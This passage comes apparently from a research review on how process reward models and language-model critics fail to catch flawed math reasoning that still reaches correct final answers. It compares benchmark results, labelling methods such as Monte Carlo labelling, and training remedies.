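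Removing the final answer is more informative for a critic, which reads the whole solution before it writes a verdict. If a right answer makes the critic less likely to report errors, hiding it should increase detection in flawed solutions that reach the right answer. Detection should fall in solutions with wrong answers if the critic uses the wrong answer as evidence of an error. The two effects could cancel in a pooled score.

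Yeadon and colleagues ran a related test in which the models saw one step at a time, with later steps hidden. Average balanced accuracy fell from 63.7 to 61.4 percent, and location accuracy fell from 26.1 to 19.6 percent. They caution that the test also split up the solution and required a decision at every step, which gave the models more chances to raise false alarms. Of the 107 erroneous solutions, 83 had wrong answers, so the averages mostly reflect the loss of the wrong answer as a clue. Deleting only the answer would better isolate its effect.

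Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed different parts of the input and measured how much a PRM's last score changed. Removing the problem changed the score least, and removing everything except the boxed answer changed it most. The PRM therefore relied on more than the answer, but it made little use of the problem, which it would need to check whether the first steps follow.

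The same was true in best-of-N. With 16 solutions per problem, the PRM raised average accuracy on four sets of problems from 64.4 to 66.5 percent. Accuracy still reached 66.1 percent when the PRM didn't see the problem. It reached 65.5 percent when the PRM saw the problem but not the first half of each solution, so an error in the hidden half would have had little chance to affect the choice. Removing the problem is a weak change, though, because a solution often restates it. A score may also move because the shortened text looks unlike anything in the PRM's training data.

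A quicker check that needs no edited text is to count how often a PRM gives its lowest score to the final step, which usually states the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that four of the PRMs they tested did this in more than 40 percent of solutions. If the lowest score were equally likely to fall on any step, the figure would be between 11 and 20 percent for solutions of five to nine steps. A high figure suggests that a PRM bases many of its verdicts on the answer, but doesn't prove it, because some solutions do go wrong at the last step.

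### Swapping the answer

Researchers can also replace the right answer with a wrong one. This creates a new error in the last step, so a critic should reject the solution regardless of how it judges step 3. The useful test is whether it flags step 3 both before and after the swap. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such edits can produce unnatural reasoning, so researchers should check the edited solutions.

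Yeadon and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the solutions untouched and changing the reference answer that the models saw. First they gave the models the true answer and said that it was correct. Average balanced accuracy rose from 63.7 to 79.6 percent. Most of the improvement came from wrong-answer solutions, where detection rose by 29.9 points. On the 24 flawed right-answer solutions, detection fell by 8.3 points, even though the prompt said that a solution could reach the right answer and still contain a false step. The 95 percent interval ran from a fall of 19.6 points to a rise of 3.0, so there is no evidence that the answer helped on these solutions.

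Next they took 82 solutions with wrong answers and told seven of the models that each wrong answer was correct, so the solutions appeared to have right answers. Detection was 65.9 points lower than when the models saw the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than when they saw no reference answer.

When told that a wrong answer was correct, the models often passed solutions in which they had already found an error. In 177 cases, a model had identified the exact first error without a reference answer. The models passed 98 of these solutions (55 percent) when told that the wrong answer was correct, but only 2 when shown the true answer. Better verifiers were also susceptible. Claude Fable 5 rejected 83 percent of the erroneous solutions without a reference answer, but only 19 percent when told that their answers were correct.

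In the reverse swap, Yeadon and colleagues used 50 sound solutions and told the models that a wrong answer, taken from another solution to the same question, was correct. Rejections rose by 58.0 points. In 83 percent of the new rejections, the model placed the error in a step before the conclusion, so it had found fault with sound reasoning to explain why the answers didn't match.

This is the clearest available evidence that a supplied answer can change how a verifier judges the steps. It doesn't show how much verifiers depend on answers they work out themselves. The models had also been told that the supplied answer was reliable, so it was reasonable for them to trust it. But some references are faulty, as in 16 of the 99 questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely.

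For PRMs, which usually receive no reference answer, a better test is to put the same flawed step in two problems. For example, cancelling the shared digit in 16/64 and 12/24 is invalid in both cases but gives the right result only for 16/64. A PRM that checks the method should give both steps low scores, while one that scores the first 0.9 and the second 0.1 is scoring the result. A valid simplification of 16/64, dividing top and bottom by 16, would serve as the control. A useful test would need many such pairs, built on less famous mistakes that are unlikely to be discussed in the PRM's training data.

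### A reporting checklist

A report on a verifier should include at least the following.

1. The definition of a flaw, and the number of problems, flawed right-answer solutions and sound controls in each set.
2. The exact model and prompt, the threshold, the rule for combining step scores, and the data used to choose them.
3. The number of verdicts per solution. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, the F1 of QwQ-32B-Preview on GSM8K was 88.0 with a vote over eight verdicts and 70.9 with one.
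4. Detection, location accuracy and false alarms on right-answer solutions, as counts as well as percentages.
5. Ranking accuracy for sound and flawed solutions to the same problem, if the verifier gives scores.
6. The result of the answer-only checker on the same data.
7. Whether the verifier saw a reference answer, its results without one, and the result of at least one removal or swap test.
8. Confidence intervals that treat solutions to the same problem as a group, and the number of cases in which the verifier gave no valid verdict.

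## What tested verifiers do with these solutions

In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested eleven process reward models (PRMs) on the 521 solutions in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. They measured how often each PRM identified the first wrong step. Only two PRMs, both from Zhang's group, did so in more than half of the solutions.

### Process reward models

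The table gives the main results, with the number of cases per set in brackets. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages and the size of each set.

| PRM | GSM8K (7) | MATH (94) | OlympiadBench (161) | Omni-MATH (259) | Published average | All 521 cases | Sound solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 1 of 7 | 12.8% | 13.7% | 14.7% | 13.9% | 14.0% | 21% |
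| Skywork-PRM-7B | 4 of 7 | 26.6% | 14.3% | 13.1% | 27.8% | 16.5% | 47% |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 3 of 7 | 27.7% | 18.0% | 20.8% | 27.4% | 21.5% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | 3 of 7 | 50.0% | 31.7% | 28.2% | 38.2% | 33.4% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 3 of 7 | 68.1% | 48.4% | 56.0% | 53.9% | 55.7% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 2 of 7 | 76.6% | 62.7% | 64.5% | 58.1% | 65.6% | 14% |

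The published average gives the four sets equal weight, so one GSM8K case affects it as much as 37 Omni-MATH cases. If every case counts equally, Skywork-PRM-7B drops from 27.8 to 16.5 percent, because it did well mainly on the seven GSM8K cases. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B rises from 58.1 to 65.6 percent.

EurusPRM-Stage2 located only 21.5 percent of the flaws and rejected 72 percent of the sound solutions. A verifier that rejected every solution at a random step would do almost as well, so this PRM shows little ability to find the flaw. The two Qwen PRMs located far more flaws and rejected far fewer sound solutions. They may have had some advantage, since the team that built them also built the benchmark, and many of its solutions came from Qwen models.

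These percentages measure location, so the share of flawed solutions that each PRM passed is lower than they suggest.

The results show whether a PRM finds flaws less often when the final answer is right. Zhang and colleagues also report accuracy on all erroneous solutions, so subtracting the right-answer cases gives the accuracy on those with wrong answers. The next table compares the two groups for MATH, which has enough cases of both kinds and a wide spread of scores.

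| PRM | Errors located, wrong answer (500) | Errors located, right answer (94) |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 19% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on Math-Shepherd data | 21% | 10% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 47% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | 48% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 68% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 74% | 77% |

Skywork-PRM-7B and the PRM trained on human labels from PRM800K were equally good at locating errors that led to wrong answers. When the final answer was right, Skywork-PRM-7B found 27 percent of the errors and the PRM800K model found 50 percent. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels also did much worse when the answer was right.

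The pattern is less clear on harder problems. On Omni-MATH, Skywork-PRM-7B did poorly on both groups, locating about 14 percent of the errors behind wrong answers and 13 percent of those behind right ones. On OlympiadBench, even Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B did worse on right answers, locating 48 percent of the errors behind them and 58 percent of those behind wrong ones. A low score on flawed solutions with right answers can therefore mean that a PRM relies on the answer or that it cannot follow the mathematics.

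Best-of-N would not have revealed these differences. Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on three kinds of labels, then used each to choose among eight solutions per problem. Average accuracy was 65.9 percent with Monte Carlo labels, 65.3 percent with labels from a language model and 64.9 percent with human labels. The order was reversed on solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, where the PRM trained on human labels did best.

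Later PRM papers often report only pooled scores. In 2026, Gan and colleagues reported an average of 65.8 on Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, below the 73.5 and 78.3 of the two Qwen PRMs. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues trained a PRM without step labels or reference answers. Its scores ranged from 58.3 on GSM8K to 39.8 on Omni-MATH, and they acknowledge that it may be worse than the best supervised PRMs at locating errors. Neither set of scores separates flawed solutions with right answers from those with wrong answers, so we can't use them to judge how a PRM handles flawed solutions with right answers, which are harder.

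Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, built a test from the same benchmark using only solutions with correct final answers. They counted a flawed solution as caught even if the verifier pointed to the wrong step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B and the small general model Qwen3-4B-Instruct both caught a large share of the flawed solutions, but they also flagged many sound ones, often for trivial reasons such as an unsimplified fraction.

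That criticism of the PRM may be too harsh. By the counts in the first table, it rejected 164 sound solutions and correctly located the error in 342 flawed ones, so at least two thirds of its rejections were justified. Ding and colleagues may have used a different threshold. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter verifier that beat both the PRM and the 32-billion-parameter model that labeled its training data.

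### Missed flaws against false alarms

A verifier with a stricter standard for accepting steps catches more flaws but also rejects more sound steps. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) collects results that show how much verifiers differ in this tradeoff. The last column is the average of the other two.

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Balanced accuracy |
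|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 58.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% | 63.0% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% | 70.6% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% | 63.1% |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and GenPRM-7B have almost the same balanced accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepts nearly everything and misses 69 percent of wrong steps, while GenPRM-7B catches 74 percent of wrong steps but rejects almost half of the correct ones. A test that used only wrong steps would therefore make GenPRM-7B look much better.

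These figures come from errors that Song and colleagues inserted into solutions, some with right final answers and some with wrong ones. They also count steps, and the labels often mark several steps after the first error as wrong. That may explain why Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B caught only 31 percent of wrong steps here but located the first error in 56 percent of the natural cases. A verifier can reject a solution by catching one of its wrong steps.

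A single flagged step is enough to reject a solution, so a small false alarm rate on steps becomes a large one on solutions. Agrawal and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to score correct steps above wrong ones that follow the same opening. The share of wrong steps it missed fell from 69 to 47 percent, but the share of correct steps it flagged rose from 4 to 13 percent. If false alarms were independent, the share of sound seven-step solutions rejected would rise from about 26 to 61 percent. The real increase is probably smaller, since false alarms tend to cluster in the same solutions.

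The retraining raised the PRM's balanced accuracy from 63 to 70 percent, so it did more than make the PRM stricter. But among the steps the PRM accepted, the share that were correct rose only from 89.4 to 91.9 percent. Most steps in the data were already correct, which left little room for improvement.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that missed flaws do more damage than false alarms. Suppose a verifier gives each solution a pass or a fail, and best-of-N picks one of those that pass. If s is the share of sound solutions, f the share of flawed solutions that pass and q the false alarm rate, then with many samples the chance of picking a sound solution approaches:

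s(1 − q) / (s(1 − q) + (1 − s)f)

The next table uses s = 0.4.

| Flawed solutions passed (f) | Sound solutions rejected (q) | Chance of picking a sound solution |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 57% |
| 10% | 0% | 87% |
| 10% | 50% | 77% |
| 0% | 50% | 100% |

If the verifier passes any flawed solutions, more sampling cannot raise the chance of getting a sound one above a fixed limit. If it passes none, false alarms only mean that the user needs more samples. Agrawal and colleagues conclude from this that false alarms merely slow the search, but that is true only when no flawed solutions pass. In the third row, where 10 percent of them pass, rejecting half of the sound solutions lowers the limit from 87 to 77 percent, because sound solutions then make up a smaller share of those that pass.

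The formula also assumes that the verifier cannot rank the solutions it passes. A verifier that gives graded scores can do better if the flawed solutions it passes tend to score lower than the sound ones.

A critic's prompt sets the balance between false alarms and missed errors, much as a threshold does for a PRM. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark that includes right answers with flawed derivations, uses a grading prompt based on a "presumption of correctness", under which the judge must accept the reasoning unless it contains one of a list of fundamental errors. This rule should reduce false alarms, but it will also let small gaps through.

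### Rubrics, error lists and step-by-step prompts

A verifier can also do better when told what to look for. Mang and colleagues compared three ways of detecting flawed solutions with right answers. The PRM ReasonFlux-PRM-7B had an F1 of about 0.38. Qwen3-4B, prompted with descriptions of the six types of flaw, reached 0.55. A reward model of the same size, trained to score solutions from 0 to 10 against a rubric (a list of criteria written for each problem), reached 0.69.

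An F1 score that treats flawed solutions as the positives depends on how common flaws are. A verifier that flagged every solution would score 0.52 if 35 percent were flawed and 0.33 if 20 percent were. Mang and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best detection, so the scores for the PRM and the rubric model are somewhat inflated. Both detected flaws best when anything below full marks counted as flawed. Even then, 17.6 percent of the solutions that the rubric model gave full marks were flawed.

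The rubric model also had help from Gemini 2.5 Pro that the other two lacked. Gemini wrote the criteria, which might tell the model to check that a solution rules out division by zero, and supplied the marks used in training. The experiment shows that a small model can detect more flaws with this help, but Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the gain came from the rubric and how much from Gemini's mathematical knowledge.

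Guo and colleagues tried ParaStepVerifier, which needs no training or rubric. For each step, it sends the model a separate request to judge whether the step follows from what came before, with the problem and the rest of the solution as context. The prompt lists kinds of error to look for, such as guessing and circular reasoning.

Checking solutions step by step raised the F1 of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 75.9 to 83.4 percent and that of Qwen3-32B from 62.8 to 82.6 percent on the 204 solutions of MathOlympiadEval. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3 percent when it judged each solution in a single request. The step-by-step check with Gemini 2.0 Flash cost an estimated $0.97 for the whole set, compared with $9.32 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

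These scores combine results for right answers, wrong answers and proofs. They also depend on a large group, the 62 IMO solutions, in which every solution appears to be flawed. All the scores that Guo and colleagues report for this group are consistent with that, so a verifier that rejected everything would have scored 100 percent on it.

Their OpenMathReasoning set is much closer to the test we need. It has 30 sound solutions and 26 flawed ones, and 22 of the flawed ones reach the right answer. Each F1 score below fits only one combination of catches and false alarms, so we can work out the counts.

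| Verifier and prompt | F1 | Flawed solutions caught (of 26) | Sound solutions rejected (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, one request | 62.8% | 16 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, one request with the error list | 73.3% | 22 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, step by step with the error list | 75.9% | 22 | 10 |
| o3-mini, one request | 69.1% | 19 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one request | 70.4% | 19 | 9 |

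The step-by-step method caught 22 flawed solutions. At most four of these had wrong answers, so it caught at least 18 of the 22 flawed solutions with right answers. It also rejected a third of the sound solutions. Rejecting all 56 solutions would have given an F1 of 63.4 percent, slightly more than Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved with a single plain request.

Most of the improvement came from the error list. Adding it to the single request raised the number of flaws caught from 16 to 22, and checking each step separately then removed two false alarms. Separate checking helped other models more. Across the whole dataset, for example, Qwen3-32B gained 14 points from the list and another 6 from separate checking.

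The plain request was also a weak baseline because the judge had to explain "how the proof correctly solves the problem", which assumes that the proof is correct. Some of the benefit of the error list may therefore come from removing that assumption.

### Reasoning models as verifiers

By January 2025, general reasoning models had higher pooled scores than the PRMs. OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 87.9 on the benchmark of Zheng and colleagues, against 78.3 for the best PRM. For flawed solutions with right answers, the published figures give only a lower bound. On Omni-MATH, o1-mini located 568 errors, at most 500 of them in solutions with wrong answers. It therefore located at least 68 of the 259 errors in solutions with right answers, or 26 percent, but the true figure could be far higher.

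The table shows newer results from the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, which measured how often eight models rejected flawed and sound solutions without seeing a reference answer. Most of the flawed solutions had wrong answers.

| Model | Flawed solutions rejected | Sound solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.9% | 17.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.9% | 10.1% |
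| Grok 4.3 | 42.6% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.8% | 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 34.3% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.6% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.2% | 92.2% |

The two strongest models are better than most of the others at both rejecting flawed solutions and accepting sound ones, so the trade-off between these goals is not fixed. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B rejected nearly as many flawed solutions as Claude Fable 5, but only by rejecting about half of all solutions. Kimi K3 was run with little reasoning to save money, so its result probably understates its ability.

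The models' average balanced accuracy fell from 63.7 percent on all the solutions to 58.6 percent on those with right answers. On average, they rejected about 52 percent of the flawed solutions with right answers and 35 percent of the sound ones. They rejected about 65 percent of the solutions with wrong answers.

Subtracting published rates gives only rough figures for the two strongest models, because the rates cover slightly different sets of solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 84 percent of the solutions with wrong answers, but only about 13 of the 24 that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. Claude Fable 5 rejected 83 percent of the solutions with wrong answers and at most 12 of the 24. These figures suggest that the most accurate verifier in the study missed at least half of the flawed solutions with right answers.

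Telling the models the right answer afterwards did little to help them catch flawed solutions that reached it. Yeadon and colleagues showed each model its own verdict, revealed the reference answer and let it reconsider. The models then rejected 94 percent of the wrong-answer solutions they had passed, but only 18 percent of the flawed right-answer ones. They also withdrew correct objections to flawed right-answer solutions 19 percentage points more often than when simply asked to think again.

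### Which flaws get through

Few experiments record which kinds of flaw a verifier catches. Yeadon and colleagues group their 24 cases by the role the error played and report the eight models' average detection rate for each group.

| Role of the error | Cases | Average detection |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired later or in an abandoned attempt | 8 | 45% |
| In a side remark | 7 | 45% |
| Numerical or algebraic slip that did not change the answer | 7 | 57% |
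| In the main argument for the answer | 2 | 88% |

The models' detection rate of 45 percent is only slightly higher than the 35 percent rate at which they rejected sound solutions. They did somewhat better on calculation errors, which a verifier can check by redoing the calculation. Their 88 percent detection rate for failures of the main argument is encouraging, but it comes from only two solutions. Some misses matter less than others, because a reader may not mind if a verifier ignores an error that the solution has already corrected.

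Missing steps seem to be harder to catch than false ones. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) used a language model as a completeness check, to test whether solutions justified their answers, and checked the answers separately. The combined result disagreed with GPT-5.4 on 17 solutions. Researchers inspected these by hand and found that the completeness check had accepted 10 solutions that left out an important step. It had been too strict on two, where it objected to an argument that reused the same pattern of reasoning. Most of the incomplete solutions followed an approach that could have led to a correct proof, so the verifier may have filled in the missing step and given the solution credit for it.

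## Why verifiers miss the flaws, and how they are trained to catch them

Many process reward models (PRMs) miss flawed steps behind right answers because they were trained on data in which such steps are labelled correct. These labels usually come from Monte Carlo labelling, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Math-Shepherd* as a substitute for expensive human labels.

### How Monte Carlo labelling works

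To label a step, developers give a model the problem and the solution up to that step, and have it finish the solution several times. A program compares each final answer with the reference answer. The hard label is "correct" if at least one completion reaches the right answer. The soft label is the share of completions that do.

In the earlier problem about cos 568°, a model used a false identity to get cos(−28°). Suppose a model writes eight completions from that step. Six continue from cos(−28°) and give the wrong answer, 28, while the other two go back to cos 208° and reach the right answer, 152. The hard label for the false step is then "correct" and the soft label is 2/8, or 0.25, although an expert would mark the step as wrong.

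The completions in that example had to repair the error, but sometimes no repair is needed. If a step cancels the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4, every completion can copy the 1/4, so the hard label is "correct" and the soft label is 1. When a solution reaches the right answer through a flawed step, it shows that the step can lead there, so some of the new completions will often reach the right answer too. The solution then enters the training data as an example of good reasoning.

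If each completion has a chance p of reaching the right answer, the chance that at least one of eight does is 1 − (1 − p)^8.

| Chance that one completion is right (p) | Average soft label | Chance that the hard label is "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 15% |
| 10% | 0.10 | 57% |
| 25% | 0.25 | 90% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 99.6% |

The table also applies to sound steps. On a very hard problem, a model might reach the correct answer from a sound step only 10 percent of the time, and 43 percent of such steps would then get the label "wrong". A flawed step on an easier problem could have the same 10 percent chance and get that label just as often.

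Requiring more successes doesn't solve this. Zhang and colleagues found that as they raised the threshold, their PRMs got worse both at locating errors and in best-of-N. The best rule was to mark a step as wrong only if all eight completions failed. No threshold would catch the cancelled 6s. A rule that required three successes would reject the false cosine step, but it would also reject 14 percent of sound steps from which the model succeeds half the time.

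Wang, Li and colleagues acknowledged that their definition of a good step adds noise, but found that it still produced a useful PRM. They labelled about 440,000 solutions, using eight completions per step. In tests that graded only final answers, the PRM chose among 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. This raised one 67-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 47.0 percent, compared with 45.4 percent for a majority vote.

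### Validity and the chance of success

A step's Monte Carlo label depends on which model finishes the solution, even though the step's validity does not. A stronger model repairs more errors, so flawed steps get better labels. Xie and colleagues found large differences between Monte Carlo and human labels regardless of the model's ability or the number of completions. Extra completions can make hard labels worse. If each completion from a flawed step has a 2 percent chance of success, the step has a 15 percent chance of being labelled "correct" with eight completions and a 73 percent chance with 64.

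Nikulkov explicitly trains a reward model to forecast its final score from the text so far. Training pulls the score at each point in the text towards the final score and towards the score at the next point. In one example, a response lists the Fibonacci numbers but has 10 where 8 should be. The score falls sharply at the 10 and partly recovers as the later numbers are correct.

A version trained on mathematics with only final-answer labels averaged an F1 of 44.9 on ProcessBench, the benchmark of Zheng and colleagues. Forecasts can therefore locate many errors, because most errors make a right answer less likely. But Nikulkov notes that the expected outcome is "not intrinsic prefix quality". If a flaw leaves the chance of a right answer unchanged, even a perfect forecast will not fall when the flaw appears. A larger model or more data would improve the forecast, but it would still miss such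 flaws.

### The same solutions with different labels

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the source of the labels matters. They labelled 860,000 solutions by the Monte Carlo method, then had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judge the steps of the same solutions. They trained a PRM on each set of labels and a third on 264,000 human-labelled examples from PRM800K. The table gives the three PRMs' F1 scores on ProcessBench.

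| Source of labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Language model | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The first two rows used the same solutions, so the gap between them comes from the labels. The human-labelled set differed in its solutions as well as its labels, so some of its advantage may come from the persuasive wrong-answer solutions that Lightman and colleagues selected for it. Its problems all came from MATH, yet it gave the best results on the two olympiad-level sets.

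Monte Carlo labels did best on GSM8K. The model that wrote the completions can solve nearly all grade-school problems, so a failure there usually means the step was wrong. Flawed solutions also rarely reach the right answer on GSM8K. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels located 12 percent of the errors and rejected 46 percent of the sound solutions, while the PRM trained on the language model's labels located 22 percent of the errors and rejected 5 percent of the sound solutions. We would expect the high rate of false alarms if Monte Carlo labelling had marked many sound steps as wrong because the model writing the completions could not finish the problem.

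### Keeping only labels that agree

Zhang and colleagues then combined Monte Carlo labelling with the language model's labels, keeping a solution only if both methods placed its first error at the same step or both found no error. About 40 percent of the 860,000 solutions remained. A PRM trained on these did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the language model's labels, but best-of-N accuracy hardly changed.

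Zhang and colleagues also applied the filter to 3 million solutions, which left 1.5 million. Hard and soft labels gave similar results before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. They suggest that noise had hidden the difference, and that soft labels make correct and incorrect steps harder to tell apart by giving many fully correct steps a value below 1.

The filter handles flawed right-answer solutions mainly by removing them. For the solution that cancels the 6s, Monte Carlo labelling finds no error, while a careful judge finds one at the cancellation. The two methods disagree, so the filter drops the solution. This stops the PRM from learning that the cancellation is acceptable, but the PRM also doesn't learn from this example that the cancellation is wrong. A flawed step stays in the data with the right label only if all eight completions fail, even though the original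 solution reached the correct answer. If each completion has a 25 percent chance of success, that happens only 10 percent of the time.

If the judge misses the flaw, neither method flags an error, and the solution stays in the data as a good example. This must happen fairly often on hard problems, because when Zhang and colleagues tested the judge as a critic, it located only 46 percent of the errors on MATH and 37 percent on Omni-MATH.

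Even so, the two PRMs trained on filtered data were the best of the eleven at finding flaws behind right answers. They probably learned to do this mostly from errors that led to wrong answers, since a false identity is false whatever the final answer is. If so, a PRM may not need many flawed solutions with right answers in its training data, as long as few of them are labelled as sound. Zhang and colleagues did not test this directly, and their PRMs also had the advantage of a large training set.

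### The drift towards judging answers

Four of the PRMs that Zhang and colleagues tested gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40 percent of solutions: Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, Skywork-PRM-7B and the two versions of EurusPRM. Their scores may have come to depend more on the answer than on the reasoning.

Monte Carlo labels encourage this. The last step leaves nothing to complete, so its label depends only on whether the answer is right. An earlier step is labelled correct if at least one completion from it reaches the right answer. A solution with an early error and a wrong answer may therefore have no "wrong" label until the last step. EurusPRM is tied more directly to the answer, because its developers trained it on labels for whole solutions and then used it to score steps.

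An experiment in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* shows how quickly a PRM can take this shortcut. The researchers trained a PRM to estimate the chance of an error in each prefix, meaning the solution from its start to a given step, and used the highest estimate to predict whether the final answer was wrong. The PRM soon made meaningful predictions only for the last prefix and gave all the others a trivial value. The last prefix contains the whole solution, so the PRM could fit the answer labels without learning where the errors were.

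Zhang and colleagues suggest that another cause is developers choosing between versions of a PRM by their best-of-N accuracy. Suppose that all the sampled solutions to a problem are flawed, but one has the right answer. A PRM that scores reasoning is not especially likely to rank that solution first, while one that scores answers will pick it and be marked correct. Over many problems, the second PRM will have higher best-of-N accuracy, so developers will keep it. This explanation is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues did not tune a single PRM for best-of-N and show that it drifted toward scoring answers. The labels alone could also cause that drift.

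An outcome reward model, which is built to score whole solutions, scored each prefix of a solution in turn. Its average F1 on ProcessBench was 38.9, higher than Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B (31.5) and both versions of EurusPRM (about 31). The outcome model was about ten times as large, but the result still shows that a model built to score steps may be no better at locating errors than one built to score whole solutions.

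### Too many correct steps

Agrawal and colleagues point to another problem, which affects human labels too. In PRM800K, 73.1 percent of the labelled steps are correct, but only 14.2 percent of whole solutions are, because one wrong step makes a solution wrong and several correct steps usually come before it. A PRM that labelled every step correct would be right about 73 percent of the time. The usual training method scores each step separately against its label, so it can reward a PRM for favouring "correct".

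Agrawal and colleagues' remedy, PRISM, trains the process reward model (PRM) on pairs of steps that could follow the same prefix, one right and one wrong. The loss for a pair is −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the right and wrong steps and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the right step's score rises relative to the wrong step's. If the right step scores 0.85 and the wrong one 0.80, training widens the 0.05 gap. Standard training would instead push the wrong step's score towards 0, which they think could also suppress valid reasoning that the two steps share.

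PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs. The researchers raised this to about 220,000 by using later steps from the same solution as wrong continuations. For instance, the root of a quadratic equation is correct but comes too early if it appears before the algebra that leads to it. They then dropped the pairs that were hardest for the PRM and presented the remaining 132,000 in order from easy to hard.

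The next table shows what each part of the method added when they retrained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The results are on PRMBench, Song and colleagues' benchmark of inserted errors.

| Extra training | Wrong steps missed | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Steps scored separately, with later steps added | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| Pairs only | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| Pairs, from easy to hard | 60.6% | 7.2% |
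| Pairs, from easy to hard, with later steps added (PRISM) | 47.1% | 12.7% |

These results cast some doubt on imbalance as the main cause. The pairs contain equal numbers of right and wrong steps, so scoring those steps separately should have helped a lot if imbalance were the main problem, but it reduced missed flaws by only 2.3 points. Comparing the steps in pairs helped more, and most of the improvement came when the pairs included later steps. Agrawal and colleagues also measured the imbalance in PRM800K, but the PRM they retrained had learned from different data, the filtered set from Zhang and colleagues.

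Using later steps as wrong continuations looks well suited to flawed right-answer solutions, because it trains a PRM to reject true results that appear without a derivation, as miracle steps do. But many steps can come in more than one order. In the earlier problem about runners, a solver can work out Carla's speed before or after Briana's. PRISM would treat one of these orders as wrong, which may explain some of the extra false alarms. It also drops every pair in which the PRM already scores the wrong step higher, so it leaves out the flaws that the PRM is worst at detecting.

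The gains did not carry over to the natural errors in ProcessBench. On its MATH part, the share of errors located rose from 67.0 to 72.6 percent after three rounds of training, but the share of sound solutions rejected roughly doubled, from 8.9 to 18.0 percent. The average F1 across the four parts fell slightly, from about 73 to 72. Agrawal and colleagues do not report separate results for solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning.

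### Newer ways to train without step labels

Several methods published in 2026 try to avoid the cost of human step labels or the noise in Monte Carlo labels. The table compares their average F1 on ProcessBench with that of the methods above. The PRMs differ in size and training data, so small differences in score mean little. The last column is an inference from how each method works.

| Training method | Average F1 | Does a right answer count as evidence that the steps are correct? |
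|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo labels (Zhang and colleagues) | 40.1 | Yes |
| Weakest step (*The Weakest Link Tells It All*) | 40.2 | Yes |
| Forecast of the final reward (Nikulkov) | 44.9 | Yes |
| No labels (Gadetsky and colleagues) | 48.4 | No |
| Human step labels (Zhang and colleagues) | 56.5 | No |
| Corrected Monte Carlo labels (Xie and colleagues) | 57.4 | Yes, unless a completion corrects the step |
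| Agreement filter, 7B model (Zhang and colleagues) | 73.5 | Only if a judge also finds no error |

Xie and colleagues start with Monte Carlo labels for 128,000 solutions. A language model finds completions that reached the right answer by explicitly correcting a step, and these no longer count in that step's favour. After training on the corrected labels, the PRM scores all the steps. If its score differs from a label by more than a threshold, the score replaces the label, and training continues. They repeat this three times, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 and then 0.1.

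The average F1 rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 after the judge's corrections and 57.4 after the repeated training. The 44.3 may be too low, because the accuracies in the same table imply an F1 of about 47. False alarms remained common on hard problems, and the final PRM rejected 38 percent of the sound Omni-MATH solutions.

This method should help with the false cosine step, because its two successful completions had to correct the error. It doesn't help with the cancelled 6s, because those completions succeed without correcting anything. Repeated training can remove labels that conflict with the PRM's scores. But if the labels always mark harmless slips as correct, the PRM can learn to do the same, and its scores will then agree with the labels.

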